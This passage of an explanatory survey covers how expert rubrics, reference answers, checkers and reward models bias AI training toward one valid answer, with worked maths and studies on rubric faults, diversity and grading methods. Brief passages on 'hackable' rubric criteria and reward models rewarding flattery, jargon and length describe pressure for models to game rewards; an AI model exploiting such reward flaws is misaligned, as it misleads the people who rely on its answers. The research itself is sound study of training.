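Researchers at Snorkel AI, another company that supplies training data, named nine categories of faults like these in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Three experts criticised 85 rubrics written by people or models. A language model proposed categories from their comments, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. The table illustrates them with invented faults in the treasurer's rubric.

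| Fault | Example in the currency rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives clear and professional advice" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Calculates the correct amount", with no figure to check against |
| Non-atomic | One item for recommending a method, calculating its value and explaining its risks |
| Missing criteria | No item on whether the advice protects against a fall in the euro |
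| Rigid | "Recommends a six-month forward contract" |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "uses a forward contract" and "agrees a future sale of the euros at a fixed rate" |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten risks" |
| Misaligned | "Predicts where the euro will be in six months" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 10 points for asking several banks, 2 for protecting the payment |

Aich and colleagues classify a rubric criterion as "rigid" when it insists on a particular tool, method or format and so penalises other reasonable ways to satisfy the request. For example, a rubric for a program that reads a spreadsheet file shouldn't require one software library if another works as well. If the user asked for that library, though, the rubric may need to require it.

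For their main finding about real rubrics, Aich and colleagues compared the weights that experts gave to criteria with the votes of a five-member panel on whether each criterion was essential. They used 60 expert-written rubrics, half from OpenAI's GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests AIs on technical tasks they carry out by typing commands. The comparison was possible for 48 of the rubrics, because the votes in the other 12 didn't distinguish between criteria. In 10 of the 48, criteria with higher weights tended to get fewer votes.

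GPT-5.5 played all five panel members, who were specialists, such as a cardiologist or a paramedic, that it had invented for each task. Where the panel and the human expert disagreed about what mattered, the expert may have been right.

Chance could also produce about this many reversals. The correlation between weights and votes averaged 0.195, and in a rubric with a dozen criteria, such a correlation typically varies by about 0.3 through chance alone. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about 12 of the 48 would come out negative. The low average is therefore stronger evidence than the 10 reversals, and it suggests that experts' weights only loosely follow what the panel considered essential.

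Wrong weights are also a different problem from reference bias, since an expert could give too many points to neat headings without caring which method an answer recommends. Both problems occur when an expert gives a personal preference the highest weight, as the treasurer did with the forward contract.

Asking the panel whether a criterion is essential is more useful for finding rigid criteria than asking whether it is accurate and relevant, the question used in PRBench. When Aich and colleagues had a model make half the criteria in each rubric rigid, the panel's average score fell by 0.87 for GDPval rubrics and 0.42 for Terminal-Bench, on a scale from −1 (no member considers a criterion essential) to 1 (all do). These faults were artificial, such as demands for an exact phrase, and a panel might find it harder to object to a criterion that requires a respected method the expert happens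 to prefer.

### Why close agreement doesn't remove the bias

Graders can agree almost perfectly when they use the same rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the grading models accounted for only 0.2%. More expensive models gave much the same scores.

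Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions and measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders are interchangeable and 0 when scores reflect nothing about the answers. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed only the detailed criteria, so the criteria had made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. The graders had agreed mainly because they were all using the same official answer.

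If that reference answer favours one valid method, graders who use it will share the bias. They will take the same points off the same answers, so their scores won't show the disagreement that could reveal a problem if they had different ideal answers. For example, if six graders apply the treasurer's first rubric correctly, each will give the forward contract 25 and the loan 10. All of the variation in scores is then between the two answers, and the intraclass correlation is 1, although the answers are equally good.

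Lin acknowledges that graders can all agree and be wrong, and checked for this with two extra sets of answers. Blank sheets always scored 0, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. But the official answers match the reference, so their scores can't show whether the graders penalize answers that differ from it. A third set of correct answers that used other methods would have tested this. No human examiners marked the answers either, so the study can't show whether they would have credited something that the models rejected.

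Many of Lin's questions had a definite answer, so the official answer is a sound standard for those. Agreement among graders is less reassuring for professional questions like the treasurer's, as it was for the two-graph rule in Riess's account. Adding graders or averaging their scores would still leave the loan at 10 points out of 25, and training a model on those scores would consistently make it less likely to recommend the loan.

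## What models learn from feedback that favours one answer

How much less likely the loan becomes depends on the size of the penalty and how far the developer lets the policy move from the starting model. Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer.

### How a small penalty grows

Developers usually measure the policy's drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

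$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for diverging from the starting model. $\beta$ is the extra reward needed to justify one more unit of divergence. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a low one lets it move away for small gains in reward.

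*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy by first defining a new distribution, in which $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and leaves $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this result as a form of Bayes' rule, with the starting probability as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

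Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose amlodipine and lisinopril are equally good answers, the starting model recommends each 50% of the time, and the raters' habits lower the reward for lisinopril by 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the odds of amlodipine rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so the best policy recommends it 88% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the factor is $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the best policy recommends amlodipine 98% of the time.

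The table compares three policies when $\beta$ is 0.1. Recommending amlodipine every time would avoid the whole penalty, but raising the rate by the last few percentage points adds more in drift than it removes in penalty.

| Share recommending amlodipine | Average penalty | Charge for drift | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 88% | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

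A gap of 0.2 is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would learn this gap from cardiologists who chose amlodipine in 55 of 100 comparisons. A policy trained with $\beta$ = 1 would also give amlodipine in 55% of its answers, but with $\beta$ = 0.1 the share would rise to 88%. Under the treasurer's first rubric, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the forward contract scores 1 and the loan scores 0.4. If both start at 50% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loan ends up in about one answer in 400.

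These figures describe the best possible policy, and real training may stop well before reaching it. Rewards also have no natural scale, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 can be a strict limit in one project and a loose one in another. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of code generation, removed the limit entirely by setting $\beta$ to 0 to isolate the effect of the reward. Without a limit, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

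### What averaging over experts does

Averaging several experts' scores might seem to protect against one expert's habits. Whether it does depends on how the penalty grows with distance. Suppose one lawyer wants advice to a client to fill two pages, short enough to read on the spot, and another wants eight, with every authority cited. If each takes off points in proportion to the square of the distance from their ideal length $a_i$, the average penalty for an answer of length $x$ is

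$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x-a_i)^2 = (x-\bar a)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of the ideals. To see why, write $x-a_i$ as $(x-\bar a)+(\bar a-a_i)$ and expand the square. The cross terms add up to zero. The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so it lowers every reward equally and has no effect on the best policy. Training on both lawyers' average scores therefore gives the same policy as training on one lawyer whose ideal is five pages. That length is too long for the first lawyer's client to read on the spot and too short for the second's authorities.

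| Length | Average squared distance | Average absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pages | 18 | 3 |
| 5 pages | 9 | 3 |
| 8 pages | 18 | 3 |

If the penalty is proportional to the distance, as in the earlier scoring equation, every length from two to eight pages has the same average penalty, so training doesn't change the starting model's preferences within that range. Adding a third lawyer who also wants eight pages makes eight the best length, because the median minimises the average absolute distance. The lawyer who wants two pages then has no influence on which length is best. With squared distance, the best length for the three lawyers would be six pages, which none of them wants.

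Unlike the squared penalty, a penalty that levels off favours an answer close to one expert's ideal over a compromise. If each of the first two lawyers rejects anything more than a page from their ideal, a two-page or eight-page answer satisfies one of them, and a five-page answer satisfies neither. The studies of expert raters described so far don't establish which of these penalties is closest to real scoring.

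A choice between two drugs has no midpoint, so averaging favours the majority. If six out of ten cardiologists always choose amlodipine and four always choose lisinopril, a reward model trained without data on who made each choice learns a reward gap of $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41, in favour of amlodipine. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a starting policy that recommends each drug equally often, the optimal policy recommends amlodipine 98% of the time, even though 40% of the cardiologists prefer lisinopril.

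### When a valid answer scores zero

Mathematics and coding models often learn from a checker that gives each answer 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

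$A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all eight answers to a question are valid, but four are in a form the checker doesn't recognise, so they score 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the four recognised answers get +1 and the other four get −1. Training therefore makes the model less likely to use the unrecognised form, even though those answers are valid. If the checker had accepted all eight, every advantage would have been 0 and the policy wouldn't have changed.

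| Eight samples | Advantage, expected form | Advantage, unexpected form | Advantage, wrong answers | Unexpected form if marked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 expected, 4 unexpected | +1 | −1 | none | 0 |
| 7 expected, 1 unexpected | +0.38 | −2.65 | none | 0 |
| 2 expected, 2 unexpected, 4 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1 |
| 4 unexpected, 4 wrong | none | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The second row is the most worrying for unusual answers, because training discourages a valid answer more strongly when it is the only one of its kind. In the last row, the model has found right answers to a question it often gets wrong, but learns nothing because every reward is the same.

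Xu and colleagues measured how often this last problem arises. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 hard mathematics questions, with eight answers per question, and used language models to recheck the rule-based checker's marks. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of questions, while the recheck found none for 35%. So for roughly one question in seven, the model had produced a correct answer that was not used in training.

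They then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer the rule-based checker rejected. Running TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with and without it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
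| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of questions that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to check by rule. The training questions were also known to produce false negatives, so a typical set would probably show less improvement. But the three standard tests may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues marked them with the rule-based checker, which favours a model that has learned to write answers in a form the checker accepts.

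Random false negatives seem to do much less harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six tests. The average fell to 47.8% when the researchers randomly rejected 10% of correct answers during training, and to 46.8% when they accepted 10% of incorrect answers.

Random errors lower the average reward for every valid answer from 1 to 0.9, so they don't favour one form over another. A checker with reference bias always gives the expected form 1 and the unexpected form 0. With $\beta$ = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the expected form over the unexpected one by about 22,000. A low overall rate of false negatives, or experiments with random noise, therefore can't show that reference bias is harmless.

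*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) comes closer to testing a consistent bias, though with simulated numbers instead of text. The researchers repeatedly fitted a model to its own output, keeping only samples that a checker selected by comparing them with its own reference data. Rare clusters and clusters far from the reference data shrank. When each round's data replaced the previous round's, the smallest cluster disappeared at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and nearly disappeared at 500. The loss was slower when new data was added to the old.

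### Training on rubrics made from reference answers

For questions that a rule-based checker can't mark, a developer can turn a reference answer into a rubric and use the rubric's score as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote an average of seven or eight criteria per question, based on a reference answer that stood in for an expert's guidance. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, a language model graded them against the rubric, and the training algorithm GRPO used the grades to update Qwen2.5-7B.

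The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a grader's overall ratings from 1 to 10. It also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so the benefit wasn't limited to tests that use rubrics. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
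|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Overall ratings, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Reference answers contain useful information, since rubrics based on them beat rubrics written without them by 3.9 points. Rubrics also seem to be a better way to use that information than direct comparison with the reference. But Gunjal and colleagues did not measure diversity. They tested each model on a single answer per question, so they could not tell whether it had stopped giving other valid answers. The HealthBench rubrics could also share some of the training rubrics' preferences, in which case a model that had learned those preferences would not lose points for them.

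One of their published examples shows how a choice made in the reference answer can become part of the reward. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. An "essential" criterion in the rubric requires a recommendation of about 150.

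An answer that recommended 780 would deserve to lose those points, but an answer that recommended 100 followed by another blood test would lose them too, even though a doctor might be able to defend it. In the version of the method that adds up fixed weights, the dose criterion accounts for 1.0 of a possible 5.3, so missing it takes 0.19 off a reward that runs from 0 to 1, almost exactly the penalty in the blood pressure example. In the best-performing version, the grader saw the rubric and gave one overall rating, which might make the penalty smaller or larger.

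### Do preference data make models repetitive?

If raters share a preference for one kind of answer, a model trained on their choices should give less varied answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer typical text, meaning text that a model would consider probable before any training on human feedback. They write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

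plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this in the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If answers A and B are equally useful, the odds of A over B change from $\pi_0(A)/\pi_0(B)$ to $(\pi_0(A)/\pi_0(B))^\gamma$. For example, if A starts at 60% and B at 40%, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the shares become 69% and 31%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is still 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6 and the shares become 92% and 8%.

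Zhang and colleagues tested whether $\alpha$ is above zero using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness score, and they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model they used to measure typicality.

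This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that the preference is unjustified. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and typical text may be easier to read. The estimates also use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula.

A preference for typical text resembles the dislike of novelty that Boudreau and colleagues suspected in grant reviewers. It differs from a preference for answers close to the rater's own ideal, because feedback from an expert with an unconventional ideal answer would pull the model away from typical text.

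Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied a model's poems were at different stages of training, using Tulu 3, a family of models with published intermediate versions. On a scale from 0% to 100%, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate demonstrations. An expert's ideal answer can affect supervised fine-tuning too, since each demonstration contains only one answer.

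Much of the variety remained in the model. Asking it for five poems with a probability for each, the prompting method the paper is named after, kept diversity at around 30%. Much of the effect may come simply from asking for several outputs. People rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for a list, and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding the probabilities made more difference for poems (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39).

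In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar responses were within and across models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses to each. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses using software meant to compare their meaning. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of requests, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

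Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are a weak comparison, because the software will rate two metaphors about time as similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. In the original data, 90% of responses to the time request compared time to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

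The Hivemind study also tested reward models on answers of similar quality, where reference bias would matter most. Twenty-five people rated each answer. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating among answers that people rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers people consider equally good, which pushes training towards one of them. Some of this drop is inevitable, though, because correlations usually fall among similar items, where there is less real variation to measure.

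### Reward models that exaggerate

A reward model can also strengthen a preference that was weak in the raters' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features of text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to increase one feature while trying to keep everything else the same. People and reward models then chose between the versions. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

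The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a given feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs that tested jargon, the reward models favoured a different answer from the human majority more than half the time. The models seem to have learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality, perhaps because good answers in the training data happened to contain more of it. Reward models could also treat the name of a popular drug as a sign of quality, although nobody in this study tested that.

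The people who judged the rewritten pairs were mostly crowd workers, not the raters whose choices had trained the reward models, so some of the gap could be a difference between the two groups. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the tendency by adding training examples in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but it rose slightly for flattery and list formatting, where the correction went too far. They didn't train a policy with either version of the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is an inference.

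### No study follows the whole path

No single study here records experts' ideal answers, trains a model on those experts' scores and then checks whether the model's answers move towards the ideals. The formula for the best policy is proved, and the TinyV experiment shows that correcting false negatives improves a trained model. HelpSteer's ratings favour typical text, and reward models can exaggerate such preferences. It is reasonable to infer that one cardiologist's preference for amlodipine would persist through all these steps and change what a chatbot recommends, but no one has observed this.

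Sameness in a model's outputs is poor evidence for it, because there are several other possible causes:

- The starting model may already favour one answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training with a KL limit carries such an imbalance into the final policy, and can almost eliminate a minority view that the starting model rarely expressed.
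- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to make a policy settle on a few of many comparably good outcomes, and that a KL limit only opposes this pressure.
- Training to follow instructions may damage a model's ability to vary its answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among options gave the same one more than 94% of the time.
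- Different developers may train on the same data or on text from one another's models, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a reason why separate models give similar answers.

An experiment could separate the raters' influence from these other causes. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, using scores from cardiologists who prefer amlodipine for one copy and from cardiologists who prefer lisinopril for the other. The other causes would affect both copies equally, so if each copy recommended the drug its raters prefer more often than the other copy did, the raters must be the reason. Using questions where trials have found the drugs equally effective would show that quality didn't justify the preference.

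### When the model is better than the rater

The same process can make a good model worse if the rater favours a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis 95% of the time for a certain kind of scan and one particular wrong diagnosis the other 5%. An expert who believes the wrong diagnosis gives it a reward 0.2 higher than the correct one. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, so the best policy is right 72% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.05, it is right only 26% of the time. In both cases, the same expert would give the model a higher average score than before.

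This problem probably becomes more common as models improve, because a larger share of their disagreements with experts will be cases where the expert is wrong. Imitating experts' answers was the least successful method in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment. On HealthBench, doctors' own answers score lower than recent models' answers, though probably in part because the doctors' answers are shorter. These results suggest that relying on experts' written answers can limit how good a model becomes. Experts may still be good judges of answers they couldn't have written.

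### When one answer is what people need

Teaching a model to favour one valid answer over another isn't always harmful. A patient who could take either drug is no worse off with a chatbot that recommends amlodipine 98% of the time. A hospital may want all its doctors and AI systems to follow one resuscitation protocol, even if another works equally well, because a team that mixes two protocols will make mistakes. Departing from the protocol is then a fault, and marking an answer down for it isn't reference bias.

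The hospital chose its protocol openly and can change it, but a preference that enters a model because most of the hired cardiologists trained in the same place may never have been anyone's decision. The preference can also affect cases where one answer is better. For example, lisinopril is often the better choice for a patient with diabetic kidney disease. Suppose its advantage for that patient is worth 0.1 in reward, but the reward model subtracts 0.2 from its score because it learned a general preference for amlodipine. If the starting model recommends each drug 50% of the time and $\beta$ = 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend amlodipine, the worse drug for this patient, 73% of the time.

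## Ways to credit valid answers the rater did not expect

A developer can change how experts judge answers before training begins, so that the model doesn't learn a habit the experts share. For example, experts can choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them.

### Comparing outputs with each other

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. On some tasks a lawyer compared three answers in pairs, and on others the lawyer scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts.

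| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the pooled order and the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations overstate how accurately a single lawyer compared answers, because they pool about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in a task. If each comparison has a 66.9% chance of favouring the better answer, a majority of the 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. Pooling improves rubric scores less when the criteria don't measure what separates the answers. In about three-quarters of criterion-level comparisons, answers from different quality levels earned the same points.

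Length also explains part of the result. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 of their earlier pairs with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The share who preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

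$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

which gives $L$ = 13.3 points and $Q$ = 7.0. Length therefore goes with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, although the margin of error runs from 44% to 94%. The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to like longer answers, because careful legal advice often takes more words, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers.

A trial for Ofqual found much less difference between methods. Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Rank ordering versus marking*, had teams of 12 to 15 examiners judge 60 answers to each of three AS-level history questions. The examiners compared pairs of answers online and also ranked all 60 using "anchor" answers of known quality. A parallel exercise used ordinary marking. All three methods produced very similar orders, and the examiners' rankings were no closer to the principal examiner's order than the marks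 were.

These results can both be right. The history examiners who compared answers worked from senior examiners' description of good answers, so they were probably looking for much the same things as the markers. The lawyers' rubrics may have missed the qualities that the researchers varied. Comparison was also quick for the lawyers because each task had only three answers. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, which would take 86 minutes at the lawyers' pace, while scoring all ten with a rubric would take 47 minutes. Holmes and colleagues found that their full set of comparisons took much longer than marking, though they thought fewer would have been enough. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, analysed GCSE English essays and concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage comparison had over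 marking.

None of these studies recorded the judges' own answers, so they can't show whether comparison reduces reference bias. One model wrote all the legal answers, so the answers in a pair probably took similar approaches. In the scoring model, comparison removes the effect of a rater's severity but not of reference bias. The usual instructions to judges may also encourage the bias. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told judges that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and that they needn't explain their choices. A treasurer who followed those instructions could prefer the forward contract to the loan just because she would have chosen it herself.

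Pooling judges' votes by majority makes a slight preference look like a firm finding. Suppose each cardiologist has a 55% chance of choosing the amlodipine answer over an equally good lisinopril answer. A majority will favour amlodipine 66% of the time with 17 judges, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. The developer can reduce this distortion by keeping the vote shares, which stay near 55%, instead of only the winner.

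Free comparison can reveal disagreement among experts that a shared rubric might hide. If 100 treasurers compare the forward contract with the loan without a rubric and 40 choose the loan, the developer can at least see that they disagree.

### Testing whether a criterion is necessary

Bare comparisons don't give the reasons that a student, a client or an auditor may need, so some researchers have tried to repair rubrics instead. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose criteria one at a time. Each criterion is added to the rubric only if it passes two tests.

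Their example is the question "Which is a prime number? (A) 21 (B) 27 (C) 29". The rubric already requires the answer 29, and the model proposes a second criterion, that the response check the options in at least two separate steps. For the first test, a model writes a response that meets the new criterion by factorising 21 and 27, then showing that 29 is prime. The model then edits the response as little as possible to make it fail the criterion, leaving only "Answer: (C)". A judging model picks the full version, so the criterion passes.

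The edit removed the whole explanation, so for the second test a model writes a new answer, the best it can that fails the criterion. It points out in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, which is a sound argument given that exactly one option is prime. The model then edits the answer so that it checks the options in two steps. The judging model rates the two versions equally good, so the criterion fails the test and stays out of the rubric.

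The treasurer's criterion "recommends a six-month forward contract" would probably get the same results. It passes the first test because deleting the contract from her own answer leaves the company unprotected. The second test starts from the best answer without a forward contract, which could be the loan. Replacing it with a forward contract gives the company the same number of dollars, so the criterion should fail the second test.

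Yang, Pan and colleagues used the finished rubrics to pick the better of two answers in nine sets of test questions, and averaged the results.

| How the rubric was made | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| A model writes it in one go | 71.07% |
| First test only | 76.11% |
| Second test only | 77.25% |
| Both tests | 79.24% |

Another of their experiments bears on how developers check human-written rubrics. A model added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench, and a second model had to pick the better version. It chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the two rubrics, which is worse than guessing, and 91% of the time when it compared answers that satisfied each of them. The experts who reviewed PRBench's criteria also read the criteria rather than comparing answers. People may do better than this model, but the result is a reason to test a criterion on answers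 before trusting it.

Training on the rubrics also helped, though not always by much. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them won 38.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, after adjusting for length, compared with 31.9% when trained on rubrics written in one go. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 44.0% and 42.2%.

Language models did all the judging in these experiments, and the tests measured how often a rubric led them to pick the better answer, not whether they gave equal marks to equally good ones. The method also fails if the writing model doesn't generate an answer that uses the loan, or if the judging model favors forward contracts as the treasurer does. It also takes a lot of computation, since a single question can go through up to ten rounds, each with several new answers, edits and checks.

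An expert could run the second test by hand. Before giving a criterion ten points, the treasurer would try to write the best possible answer that fails it, then ask a colleague whether that answer is any worse than one that meets it. Testing all 19,356 of PRBench's criteria would take more than 3,200 hours at ten minutes each. Testing only the heavily weighted criteria that name a method would take far less time, and those criteria do the most harm when they are too narrow.

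### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the opposite fault, where a rubric omits a good feature because its author never thought of it. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an unnecessary remark about acidic conditions.

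Their method starts from a human-written rubric. At each training step, the current model and an earlier version of it each answer the same question eight times. A language model compares the answers in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the rubric, which then sets the reward for that step.

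The researchers trained one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on everyday questions and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They trained another copy on expert questions in science and mathematics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K.

| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, wins adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
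| Arena-Hard, wins | 50.0% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, correct | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.5% |

The added criteria improved every result, but the large gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points when the test adjusts for answer length. As with the lawyers' comparisons, much of the apparent improvement in judgement may be a preference for longer answers.

This method still underrates an unexpected but valid answer because it never removes a criterion. Under the treasurer's first rubric, the loan scores 10 out of 25 and the forward contract scores 25, a gap of 60% of the total. Adding a ten-point criterion that both answers meet, such as "protects the company if the euro falls", raises the scores to 20 and 35 out of 35, but the gap is still 43%. Reducing it to 10% would require adding 125 points in total that both answers earn.

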